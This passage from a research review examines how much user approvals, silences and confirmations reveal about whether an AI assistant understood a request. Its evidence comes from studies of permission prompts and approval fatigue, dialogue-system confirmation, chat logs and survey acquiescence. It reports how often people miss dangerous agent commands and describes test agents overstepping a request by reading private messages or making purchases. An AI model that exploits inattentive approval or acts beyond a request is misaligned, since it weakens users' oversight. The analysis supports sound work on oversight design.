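Letting people edit the plans brought mixed results. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits slightly improved the flawed currency plan, and correct outcomes for that errand rose from none to between 10% and 13%. But people also made good plans worse. The alarm-setting plan's average grade fell from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and correct outcomes fell too. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", which would have worked better for the alarm.

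People can judge plans reasonably well when that is their task. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms, and paid a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. Half of the language model's plans were wrong, and participants judged 76% of all its plans correctly. If they were equally accurate on correct and wrong plans, which the published average doesn't show, they were about 3.2 times as likely to accept a correct plan as a wrong one. The puzzle had complete rules, so a patient reader could find any error by tracing the robot's moves.

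In another part of that experiment, participants chose a step from which the model should rewrite its plan, and then judged the new version. Their accuracy was 69%, down from 76%, though the difference could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suspect that people checked the revised plan less critically because they assumed that revising it had fixed it. That would resemble what happened after the clarifying questions, when people had also helped shape the answer.

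### Dictation, drafts and database queries

At work, people approve AI output that they are responsible for and often know a lot about. The studies of clinicians here counted naturally occurring errors, which show which errors people approve but not how often they approve sound output.

Dictation closely parallels a restatement, because the software gives doctors a written version of their own words and they sign it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* followed 217 notes from the first automatic transcript to the signature. The error rate was 7.4% in the transcript, 0.4% after professional transcriptionists had edited it and 0.3% after the doctors had signed. Although only the doctors knew what they had meant to say, they left in most of the errors the transcriptionists had missed. Those errors were presumably harder to see, and the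 rounded figures don't allow a precise catch rate. Even so, a doctor's signature added little evidence that the words in a note were correct.

Clinicians seem better at filtering drafts of messages to patients, at least when they can decline to use one. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors and found 0.27 per draft among those that clinicians used, against a comparison figure of 0.69. A clinician's decision to use a draft was therefore some evidence of its quality. But the remaining errors were more often subtle failures of reasoning, such as not telling the patient when to seek urgent help.

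An omission of this kind gives the reader no wrong statement to object to. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations from a recording, makes the same point about clinical notes, where the reader has to recognise what is absent to find an omission. Restatements have the same problem. A user who asked for the old drafts to be deleted, except the ones from the legal team, can easily approve "I'll delete the old drafts" because it repeats part of the request correctly and only leaves out the exception.

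Correcting a draft can also introduce new errors. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some from AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, though the researchers saw signs of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output. Doctors saved effort when they told the model what to change instead of editing the text themselves, but the revisions introduced errors. A draft that an assistant has corrected therefore needs to be checked again.

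There is no figure for how often people accept a database query that misreads their question. An assistant can turn a question such as "how many customers came back last year?" into a query that runs without an error but counts the wrong people. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) names as its main open question whether users catch such queries, and proposes planting some to find out. Its participants could read the query language, but most people who ask a database a question in plain English cannot, and they may be able to judge only whether the number looks plausible.

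### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares the experiments and includes the review of AI ratings in *EduPanel* from the discussion of how to measure both rates.

| What people judged | Faulty items accepted | Sound items accepted | Likelihood ratio | What they could check against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot plans, with a bonus for correct verdicts | about 24% | about 76% | about 3.2 | The rules of the puzzle |
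| Recommendations, no questions first | 39% | 61% | 1.6 | A brief on the screen |
| Recommendations after questions | 52% | 76% | 1.5 | A brief on the screen |
| AI ratings of teaching videos | 56% | 90% | 1.6 | Their own expertise |
| Agent plans for errands | 87% | 87% | 1.0 | The request and the agent's rules |
| A swapped choice | 91% | not reported | at most 1.1 | Their memory |

The two right-hand columns are somewhat correlated. People did best when everything they needed was in front of them, and worst when they had to rely on memory or predict what software would do. Having the information at hand probably matters more than expertise, since the teaching experts did no better than members of the public who had a brief to consult. A user who approves a restatement can usually see their original request on the screen, but what they meant and didn't write is only in their head.

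How people understood their task must also matter. The robot-plan participants knew that plans could be wrong and that they would be rewarded for spotting errors. Zheng and colleagues asked for an evaluation without hinting at errors, and Wu asked people to explain a choice, which assumed the choice was theirs. Everyday approval is more like the last two studies. People ask an assistant for help because they want something done, and they have to click approve to get the result.

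Objecting also took much more effort in some experiments than in others. People could reject a robot plan with one answer, but to object to a swapped choice they had to write a protest without being prompted. Because the experiments differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference affected the acceptance rates.

Studies also differ in what they count as catching an error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares earlier experiments on AI errors, whose measures range from whether people copied or corrected the AI's text to whether they named the right medical condition. A catch rate on its own can also mislead. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) points out that a language model that calls every clinical note faulty can get a high score without telling good notes from bad. A user who suspects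 every answer can likewise have a high catch rate without telling right answers from wrong ones.

People also seem more likely to notice a change when they care about the matter. Wu cites earlier choice-blindness experiments in which people missed 87% of swaps between photographs of faces they had picked, but only half to two thirds of reversals of their own moral and political views. A request that users make for their own purposes is probably closer to a conviction than to a preference between two unfamiliar paragraphs. If so, users may catch misreadings of what they care about most at a higher rate than Wu's 9%, but still miss details that they only come to care about later.

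## What do habitual clicks and silence tell?

A click that a user repeats dozens of times a day is almost no evidence that an assistant understood. Silence can be better evidence, depending on what the assistant said just before it. Most people correct a mistake about something they know, such as a departure time, when the assistant asks directly about that one thing, but most say nothing when the assistant only mentions it in passing.

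Participants in experiments with planted faults usually judge only a few items each. A programmer using an AI agent at work may have to approve something every few seconds, while someone chatting with an assistant may never be asked to approve anything.

### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

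A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. But a high approval rate does limit how much a yes can add. Another way to write the updating rule is:

confidence after a yes = prior confidence × true acceptance rate ÷ approval rate

Users can't approve more than 100% of what an assistant gets right, so if they approve 97% of everything, a yes can multiply its confidence by at most 1.03. An assistant that was 80% sure would become at most 82% sure, because 97% approval would require users to say yes to at least 85% of its mistakes. Plans don't have such a tight limit, since users approve only 61% of them. A yes to a plan can still be uninformative, as it was among He and colleagues' participants, who trusted sound and flawed plans equally.

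Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out how closely people read permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even if the testers approved every harmless command, the likelihood ratio of their approval was at most 1.16 overall and 1.05 late in a session.

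The testers weren't working on their own projects, and developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to want human review to look poor. It doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly, which would explain part of the drop without fatigue.

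### Approval fatigue

Researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for the decline in people's attention over a run of requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and a third said they had become less careful over time. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could pick more than one answer). One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

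In the same survey, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Yet most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. People may overestimate their vigilance, or they may be more careful with their own work than with a vendor's test project.

Reviews of finished code show a similar drift, though the cause is less certain. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

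Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, reasoning that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting just as closely. But reviewers often comment to point out problems, so better code would also have drawn fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not directly measure code quality.

Some users get rid of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. New users let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users may still be paying attention, since *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which they approved more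 automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who works this way shows agreement by not stepping in, which is evidence only if they are watching.

People catch more when the prompts are few and plainly worded. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day, approving or refusing each of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2.3.

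These participants spent less than two and a half minutes on all 18 decisions, so they had little time to grow tired. They also had more reason to look closely than a programmer on an ordinary day, because more than a third of the actions overstepped the request. Yan's prompts probably helped too, because they described each action in everyday language, whereas coding agents often show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully doesn't know what they are approving.

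### Permission is not agreement about meaning

A user can also think carefully about an action and approve it for reasons unrelated to the original request. Thirty of Yan's 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task didn't call for it. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Those who approved the call may have just liked the idea. If the agent took their yes as proof that the original request had included a phone call, it would misunderstand what they meant and might start making calls nobody wanted.

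Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since fatigue can also lead users to approve repeatedly. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent then did something different from what the interviewee had expected.

For the same reason, Anthropic's planted command measures whether people notice danger, not how often they accept a misreading. The figure for plans is more relevant to interpretation, because a plan partly shows how the agent understood the task. Users who reject nearly four plans in ten are clearly willing to push back on some proposals, even if they approve commands with little scrutiny. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily a misreading. The user may just want a different option, as people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment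 often did.

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of telephone dialogue systems had to interpret silence long before chatbots became common. Speech recognition often made mistakes, so the systems checked the results with callers. In explicit confirmation, the system asks, "Did you say Boston?" In implicit confirmation, it includes what it heard in its next question: "Flying to Boston. What day?" This saves a turn if the caller is going to Boston, but a caller who wants Austin has to ignore the question and correct the assumption behind it.

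*Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) studied how callers responded to both in a system for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. Annotators used transcripts of the calls to determine which values the system had right. The table shows how often callers left a value uncorrected in their next reply. The last column assumes that the system's confidence in the value was 80% beforehand.

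| How the system raised the value | Right values left uncorrected | Wrong values left uncorrected | Likelihood ratio of no correction | Confidence after no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: "Did you say 10 a.m.?" | 100% | 10% | 9.6 | 0.97 |
| Implicit: "starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?" | 99.6% | 52% | 1.9 | 0.89 |
| In passing: "I found 3 rooms Monday between 2 and 4 p.m." | 99.6% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.85 |

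A spoken yes to an explicit question was even stronger evidence. Callers said yes to 94% of right values and 1% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of very roughly 90. When the value was wrong, 72% said no, and most of the others repeated the right value.

These ratios are far higher than those for AI plans and recommendations, which ranged from about 1 to 3. The callers had only one short value to check and already knew the correct answer. Users who approve an AI's plan often have neither advantage. A yes can be strong evidence, but only if the assistant asks about something specific.

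*Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, an earlier study by Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues of calls by 20 people to two Dutch train-timetable services, found somewhat more mistaken yeses. When asked outright, callers said yes to 93% of right values and 6% of wrong ones, a ratio of 15. But the researchers left out 44 of their 487 exchanges, including some in which callers accepted a wrong result. If all 44 had been mistaken yeses to an explicit question, the 6% would rise to 32% and the ratio would fall to about 3.

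Callers to the Dutch services also corrected 92% of wrong values after implicit confirmation, compared with 48% in Bohus's study. Krahmer and colleagues had only 29 such cases, and the exclusions may have removed some of the kind of silences that Bohus counted.

Many of those silences were sensible. If a caller only needs a room on Friday morning, it doesn't matter that the system has also recorded a request for a whiteboard. Callers let 118 wrong values pass after implicit confirmation. They later corrected 49 of them, including 47 that would have spoiled the booking. They never corrected another 14 errors that mattered. So about half of the 118 were harmless, and callers eventually corrected roughly three quarters of the rest.

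As a task goes on, silence becomes better evidence that the AI understood, because people return to the mistakes that get in their way. Waiting for that evidence helps only while a mistake can still be undone.

### How the systems learned from replies

Bohus's booking system originally followed fixed rules. If a caller said yes to an explicit question, the system raised its confidence in the value to 95%, and if the caller said no, it dropped the value. After an implicit confirmation, it treated silence as a yes, raising its confidence to 95% unless it heard a no or a different value. This rule barely helped. Among the values it confirmed implicitly, the system was wrong about 30.3% before the caller replied and 26.1% afterwards.

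Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, proposed learning from past calls how much each kind of reply should change the system's confidence. This is called belief updating. Their simplest model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the situation:

log(odds that the value is right) = w₀ + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Adding to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds, so each feature acts much like a likelihood ratio in the updating rule. But the model fits all the weights together, so it can allow for overlap between features. The features included the system's earlier confidence, whether the reply contained a yes, a no or a new value, how long the reply was, and how often the speech recogniser got that value wrong. Bohus trained a separate model for each kind of confirmation, because a "yes" after "Did you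 say Boston?" doesn't mean the same as a "yes" after "Flying to Boston. What day?"

| | Wrong before the reply | Wrong after fixed rules | Wrong after the learned model | Wrong after a simple rule with perfect transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | 30.8% | 16.5% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| Implicit confirmation | 30.3% | 26.1% | 14.0% | 18.3% |

The simple rule in the last column treats a value as right unless the caller corrects it, and it uses a perfect record of the caller's words. This left few errors after explicit questions. After implicit ones, the rule was still wrong 18.3% of the time because callers let some wrong values pass without objecting, which a more accurate record can't fix. The learned model did better, even with a less accurate record, because it also considered how doubtful the value was initially.

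In an example from Bohus, the system hears "Boston" as the departure city with only 23% confidence, so it asks the caller. The reply sounds like "no no Austin Aspen", which leaves Aspen at 42%, Austin at 23% and Boston at 10%. The system then says "from Aspen … where to?" and the caller answers "yes, to San Francisco". This raises Aspen to 68%, roughly tripling its odds, whereas the old rule would have raised it to 95%.

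*A K Hypotheses + Other Belief Updating Model* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2006) reports a user study in which belief updating made callers more likely to complete their tasks and made conversations more efficient. Bohus and Rudnicky later found a small defect in how they had selected and evaluated features, but corrected tests on several problems gave similar results.

Callers' replies could also be used to train the system to detect when it had probably misheard. In Bohus and Rudnicky (2007), *Implicitly-supervised learning in spoken language interfaces*, a yes to an explicit question marked the caller's previous words as correctly understood, and a no marked them as misunderstood. These labels were right 82.5% of the time for people phoning a real bus information line in Pittsburgh, and 89.9% in the room-booking study. Some of the errors happened because the system misheard the yes or no, which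 can't happen with typed replies. The labels covered only 33% of what the bus callers said and 11% of what the room bookers said, because the systems didn't always ask and callers didn't always give a plain answer.

### Silence in chat logs

A chat assistant that simply answers comes close to implicit confirmation, because its answer gives some idea of how it interpreted the question. The user can then correct it, rephrase the question, say thanks, move on or leave.

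Most failures draw no complaint. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found failures in 63%. In 79% of these failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed. In one type, which they call the silent mismatch, the AI gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant. This type was more common than all the visible failures combined.

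If users never complained about good answers, the absence of a complaint would have a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.79, or about 1.3. Groundless complaints would lower it. But 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, so their logs couldn't include a reaction to the answer. In longer conversations, users didn't complain about half of the failures, which gives a ratio of at most 2.0. That is close to the 1.9 for callers who didn't object to an implicit confirmation, although the two studies counted very different kinds of failure.

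Leaving is particularly hard to interpret, because the log can look the same whether the user gave up, was satisfied with a wrong answer, or got a right one. Potts and Sudhof call an abrupt, unexplained end to a failed conversation a walkaway, and it was the most common type of ending.

When the researchers had models from 2025 and 2026 answer 2,000 of the old requests, failures fell from 42% to under 10%. The researchers again classed most of these failures as invisible, but the original users never saw the new answers, so we can't tell from this how people react to mistakes by current models.

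Programmers complain far more. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back on the agent's work in about 46% of turns and interrupted it in 4.5%, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. Programmers can run the code and see it fail, which probably explains much of the difference. Developers who share their sessions may also be unusually engaged, and language models did the labelling here too.

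Developers don't always tell the agent when they are dissatisfied. Before saving their work to the project, they deleted about 30% of the code the agents wrote. Some of that code may have been temporary, but a log of the conversation alone would not show the deletions.

The way a study labels user messages can make silence look like acceptance. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, labels a message as no pushback if the user accepts the work and moves on, gives the next step or answers the agent's question. This is a reasonable way to count objections, but the no-pushback category also includes users who never noticed a mistake.

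### Thanks and corrections

Users rarely say when an answer was good. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations for praise and for four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it had left out. In the 34 conversations from everyday ChatGPT use, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback. Later messages were often negative too, and praise was rare.

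Those 30 messages don't show that the assistant misread nearly everyone. All 34 users had chosen to write again, and the negative categories include requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which may ask for something the user hadn't mentioned before.

Automatic counts of feedback can be far off. When the older model GPT-4o-mini was prompted to find feedback in the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

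Liu and colleagues found that users of a website for comparing models often praised a model for going along with an improper request. Such praise is a poor guide for training, but it may still be sincere evidence that the model understood what the user wanted.

Corrections are more useful for their content than as a score. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), two models revised answers that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. Another model judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check. They agreed much better in a second test, which used good answers with planted errors. In that test, feedback raised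 the larger model's rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%.

Only 48% of the real complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question, according to a model's judgment. In one example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The assistant hadn't misread the original message, but the recipe wasn't what the user wanted, and other people's reactions to it couldn't have shown that.

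## Why do people say yes when they do not mean it?

People are most likely to say yes without meaning it when they have no clear answer of their own. Survey researchers have studied this for decades as acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements or answer yes to questions regardless of their content. Their findings apply fairly well when an AI asks about something the user has never considered, but poorly when the user already knows the answer, such as whether they said Boston.

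### Asking the question both ways

Researchers can't tell from a single yes whether the person meant it, so they ask one randomly chosen group whether they agree with a statement and another whether they agree with its reverse. If people answer only according to their views, the share who agree with the statement should match the share who disagree with the reverse.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether they agree that an assistant should ask questions before it starts work, and another 1,000 whether they agree that it should start without asking. In each group, 200 people agree with any statement, and the other 800 answer sincerely and split evenly. Each statement then gets 600 yeses (200 + 400), a 60% majority, even though the two statements are opposites.

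Averaging the 60% who agreed with the first statement and the 40% who disagreed with the second gives 50%, the true split among people who answered sincerely. The 20-point gap between the two figures is the share who agree with anything. This correction assumes that the habit of agreeing distorts both versions equally. If all the habitual agreers wanted an assistant that asks, real support would be 60%, not 50%.

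Researchers can also give the same people both the original and reversed versions of each statement. When the psychologist Douglas Jackson did this with a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes, people who agreed with more of the original statements also tended to agree with more of the reversed ones.

People may also agree with two opposites because both sound desirable, not just out of habit. *Item-pair measures of acquiescence*, by Vésteinsdóttir, Asgeirsdottir and colleagues, reports on 849 Icelandic students who answered a personality questionnaire containing 16 pairs of supposedly opposite descriptions. The share who agreed with both halves of a pair ranged from 4% to 52%, and it tended to be higher when other students rated both halves as desirable (the correlations were 0.75 and 0.66 in two groups of raters). A user may likewise accept both "you want a thorough report" and "you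 want a short report" because both sound like good things to want.

### How far the wording moves the answers

Patients in Nigeria reported less satisfaction with their care when survey statements were worded negatively. In *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys*, Dunsch, Evans and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,200 patients to respond to either the usual positive statements or negative ones. Satisfaction averaged 95% with the positive wording and 87% with the negative. It fell on ten of the eleven items, according to the World Bank's *Pitfalls of Patient Satisfaction Surveys and How to Avoid Them*.

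Political surveys have produced larger gaps. In experiments published in 2023, Hill and Roberts tested 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts on people in the United States and China, each in an original and a reversed form. For all but one question, more people endorsed the original claim when they could do so by agreeing with it than when they had to disagree with the reversed form. Paying people for correct answers did not remove this bias. Hill and Roberts (2025) later corrected a coding error that had affected their findings on education.

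| Claim | Endorsed by agreeing with it | Endorsed by disagreeing with its reverse | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab fees were reasonable (Nigeria) | 88% | 69% | 19 |
| People sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly | 24% | 12% | 12 |
| Presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat | 80% | 52% | 28 |
| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% | 42 |

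Some of these reversals aren't exact opposites. The reverse of "reasonable" was "too expensive", and a patient could think a fee is fair and still struggle to pay it. But Hill and Roberts found the same pattern in 35 questions where the two versions differed by little more than the word "not".

The twelve-point gap matters most for rare beliefs. It makes little difference to a claim that most people accept, but it doubles the apparent support for violence.

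A good part of the bias may come from people who barely read the questions. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* repeated some of the American questions on the original survey platform and on a panel with better-quality respondents. The average gap was about 15 points in the original survey, 12 in the repeat on the same platform, and 5 on the better panel. The researchers blamed inattentive and fraudulent respondents for the original study's odd results on education, and found that attention checks alone didn't fix the problem.

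### Offering the answers instead of a statement

Researchers can also study the bias by comparing agree/disagree items with direct questions that list the possible answers. For example, they can ask people how often doctors discuss a treatment with their patients, from "never" to "always", or whether they agree that doctors usually discuss it.

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, tested both kinds in large European surveys. Respondents gave their opinion in one format and then, about an hour later, in another. From the correlations between answers, the researchers estimated how much of the variation reflected the opinion itself. They called this quality, and calculated it as:

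quality = reliability × validity

Random error lowers a question's reliability, and a format that pushes a person's answers in a consistent direction, as a habit of agreeing would, lowers its validity. A question's quality is its reliability multiplied by its validity. On average across 14 countries, a direct question about whether family doctors treat patients as equals had a reliability of 0.76 and a validity of 1, for a quality of 0.76. When people were asked whether they agreed that doctors "usually" do so, reliability was 0.59 and validity 0.68, for a quality of 0.40. Replacing "usually" with "rarely" lowered the quality to 0.18.

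The direct format didn't always score higher. On whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients, it scored only 0.21, while the "usually" statement scored 0.48. Saris and colleagues suspect that most people don't know what their doctors keep from them. If they are right, a better question can't help much when people don't know the answer.

Random error, as well as acquiescence, could have lowered the scores. In a second experiment, people rated statements about their jobs from "not at all true" to "very true". Quality averaged about 0.6, compared with 0.8 for direct questions, and the loss came from random error. People have to work out their answer and then convert it into agreement or disagreement, which adds a step where they can go wrong. Somebody who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be miserable, or may be happy all the time and think "generally" is too weak. If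 a user just says no to an AI's restatement, the answer is ambiguous in the same way.

### Politeness, saved effort and belief

People may acquiesce to be pleasant, or because they think the statement is the view of a researcher who knows more than they do. If so, they should agree less when nobody is there to please. According to the World Bank, patients' reported satisfaction with their care in Paraguay was 40% lower when they were asked at home a few days later. That fits a social explanation, but by then the patients also knew whether the treatment had worked. Politeness towards an interviewer can't explain the whole effect, because Hill and Roberts found large gaps in online surveys.

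A second explanation is satisficing, which means settling for a good enough answer instead of working out the best one. On this account, people checking a claim look first for reasons to believe it, so someone in a hurry finds one, stops and says yes. False yeses should therefore be more common when questions are hard and less common when people are motivated.

The evidence that people say yes to save effort is mixed. The smaller gap on the better survey panel supports this explanation, but payments didn't remove the bias, which counts somewhat against it. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues also found that people agreed with difficult items no more often than with easy ones (55% and 54%), and that agreement didn't rise towards the end of the questionnaire. However, they judged difficulty from only twelve interviews, and the questionnaire had just 44 items, so it would have tired few people.

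A third account comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people accept a claim as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a second, more effortful step. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* summarises how Knowles and Condon applied this to questionnaires. In their account, a respondent first accepts the item automatically, then may reconsider it. People who lack the ability or motivation to reconsider agree with everything.

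Gilbert's account predicts that a no takes longer than a yes, and that mental load produces more yeses even from people who want to answer correctly. Knowles and Condon tested both predictions by asking people whether each trait in 50 pairs of opposites described them. Someone who answers consistently should say "me" to about half the traits. People said "me" more often under extra mental load, and with or without the load, they took longer to say "not me" than "me".

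In *Uncovering the Role of Foreign Language on Acquiescence*, Hu, Suitner and Navarrete (2024) used a foreign language to increase mental load. In three experiments, 413 Italian speakers judged whether each of 100 traits described them, in either Italian or English. They took longer to reject a trait than to accept it, and the difference was larger in English. In the two experiments that excluded unfamiliar English words, the odds of answering "me" were about 17% higher in English, a small effect that would raise a 50% acceptance rate to 54%. In the first experiment, where the researchers couldn't exclude those words, there was no significant difference.

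Slow rejections are consistent with both Gilbert's account and satisficing, because a person who searches memory for reasons why a trait fits will also say yes quickly and say no only after the search fails. The two accounts differ more clearly about someone who is motivated but distracted, such as a user reading a restatement during a meeting. If people say yes because they lack motivation, that user should be fairly unlikely to approve a misreading. If everyone accepts a statement before evaluating it, the user may still approve one, because the distraction interrupts the step where they would have rejected it.

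### Opinions about a law that did not exist

People also give opinions on things they cannot know about. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill asked Americans what they thought of the Metallic Metals Act, which he had made up. He offered four answers, including that it would be a good move for the United States and that it should be left to the states, and 70% of people chose one.

That figure is famous but poorly documented. Gill's article left out the sample size and how hard the interviewers pressed for an answer. Decades later, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser looked for records of the survey, found none, and concluded that it was best treated as an anecdote. Their own research found that people do offer opinions on unfamiliar subjects, but less often than Gill's figure suggests. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati estimated that 20% to 40% of Americans will do so.

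Gill's respondents chose from four options rather than agreeing with a statement, so this isn't acquiescence in the strict sense. They had no easy way to say that they had never heard of the act. An AI can put a user in the same position by asking whether to "preserve the existing abstraction layer" in a program. A user who doesn't know what that is may still choose an answer, perhaps to avoid looking ignorant, and the AI will record a preference the user didn't have before it asked.

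### Which requests the survey findings fit

Researchers who test draft questionnaires sometimes ask people how they understood a question, which is close to what an AI does when it restates what a user said and asks if that is right. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) analysed 67 such interviews in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*. After each answer, interviewers asked 41 people whether they had read the question in a particular way, which the researchers had chosen because it was unlikely. They asked the other 26 an open question about how they had read it. For example, after a draft question about judging people by their own actions and not by those of their families, interviewers asked the first group whether they had thought mainly of strangers doing the judging, and asked the second group "who were you picturing doing the judging?"

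On average, people said yes to 45% of the unlikely readings. People in the open group mentioned the same readings only 23% of the time, even though interviewers could offer them a list of options if they got stuck. If the open answers show how often people really held those readings, about half the yeses were false. If we count only people who gave the unlikely reading and no other, the figures are 39% and 10%, which would make about three quarters of the yeses false.

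We can calculate a likelihood ratio from the first pair of figures. Even if everyone who held the unlikely reading said yes, the other yeses, which made up 22% of all cases, came from the 77% of cases in which people didn't hold it. That makes the false acceptance rate at least 29% and the likelihood ratio at most 3.4. The true ratio could be somewhat higher if people who answered openly left out some of what they had thought. Conrad and colleagues doubt that these people forgot much, because the interviewer asked almost immediately.

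By contrast, callers to Bohus's room-booking system knew what they wanted and needed the booking to be right, and they said yes to only 1% of wrong values. The interviewees had to reconstruct a passing thought, and nothing depended on their answer. The comparison shows that the rate of false agreement varies between situations, but it can't show whether knowledge or stakes matters more, because both differ here.

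Hill and Roberts's results also suggest that people are more likely to say yes when they know little about the subject. Many of their largest gaps were among Chinese respondents answering questions about American conspiracy theories, which few of them would have known. Americans' answers showed little bias when they were asked whether China had created the coronavirus as a weapon, a claim widely discussed at the time.

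Strong opinions may protect people from bias less than knowledge does. Hill told IGCC, a University of California research institute, that strong conservatives and liberals had shown more bias than less political people, which was surprising because their beliefs should have been the most consistent. But someone can have firm political views and still not know what a candidate said in a debate. A user can likewise feel strongly that a report should be excellent without knowing how long it should be.

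The survey findings should therefore apply to requests about tone or layout that the user hasn't thought through, to technical choices they don't understand, and to general questions such as "was this helpful?" They should apply much less to names, dates, amounts and destinations that the user had in mind before asking. Many requests contain both kinds of detail. The user with the shared folder knows that duplicate drafts should be removed, but may never have considered whether a file that nobody has opened for a year counts as unneeded. If the AI restates both points and the user says yes, that could be strong evidence that it understood what to do with the drafts, but almost no evidence about the old files.

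Correcting an assistant takes extra turns, which gives users another reason to agree. Survey respondents usually lack this reason, because disagreeing in a survey takes no more effort than agreeing.

Even so, habitual agreement probably explains only part of the false acceptance in experiments with AI. A common estimate is that 10% to 20% of survey respondents agree regardless of content. If that share of users approved everything and the rest judged perfectly, a yes would have a likelihood ratio of 5 to 10. In most of the experiments with planted faults, the ratio was below 2 and people accepted at least 39% of the faulty items. Habitual agreement at the survey rate would therefore explain at most about half of those acceptances. The rest presumably came from people who missed the fault, or who had doubts but didn't pursue them, as some of Zheng and colleagues' participants reported.

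## Which users are most likely to say yes regardless?

Users are most likely to approve a misreading when they are unsure of the subject, have too much on their minds, are working in a second language or are used to deferring to whoever asks. Most of these depend on the situation, so a user who checks carefully in the morning may agree to almost anything by evening.

A user under stress may not notice that the assistant has misread the request, but a deferential user may notice and keep quiet.

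### Believing a suggestion or just going along

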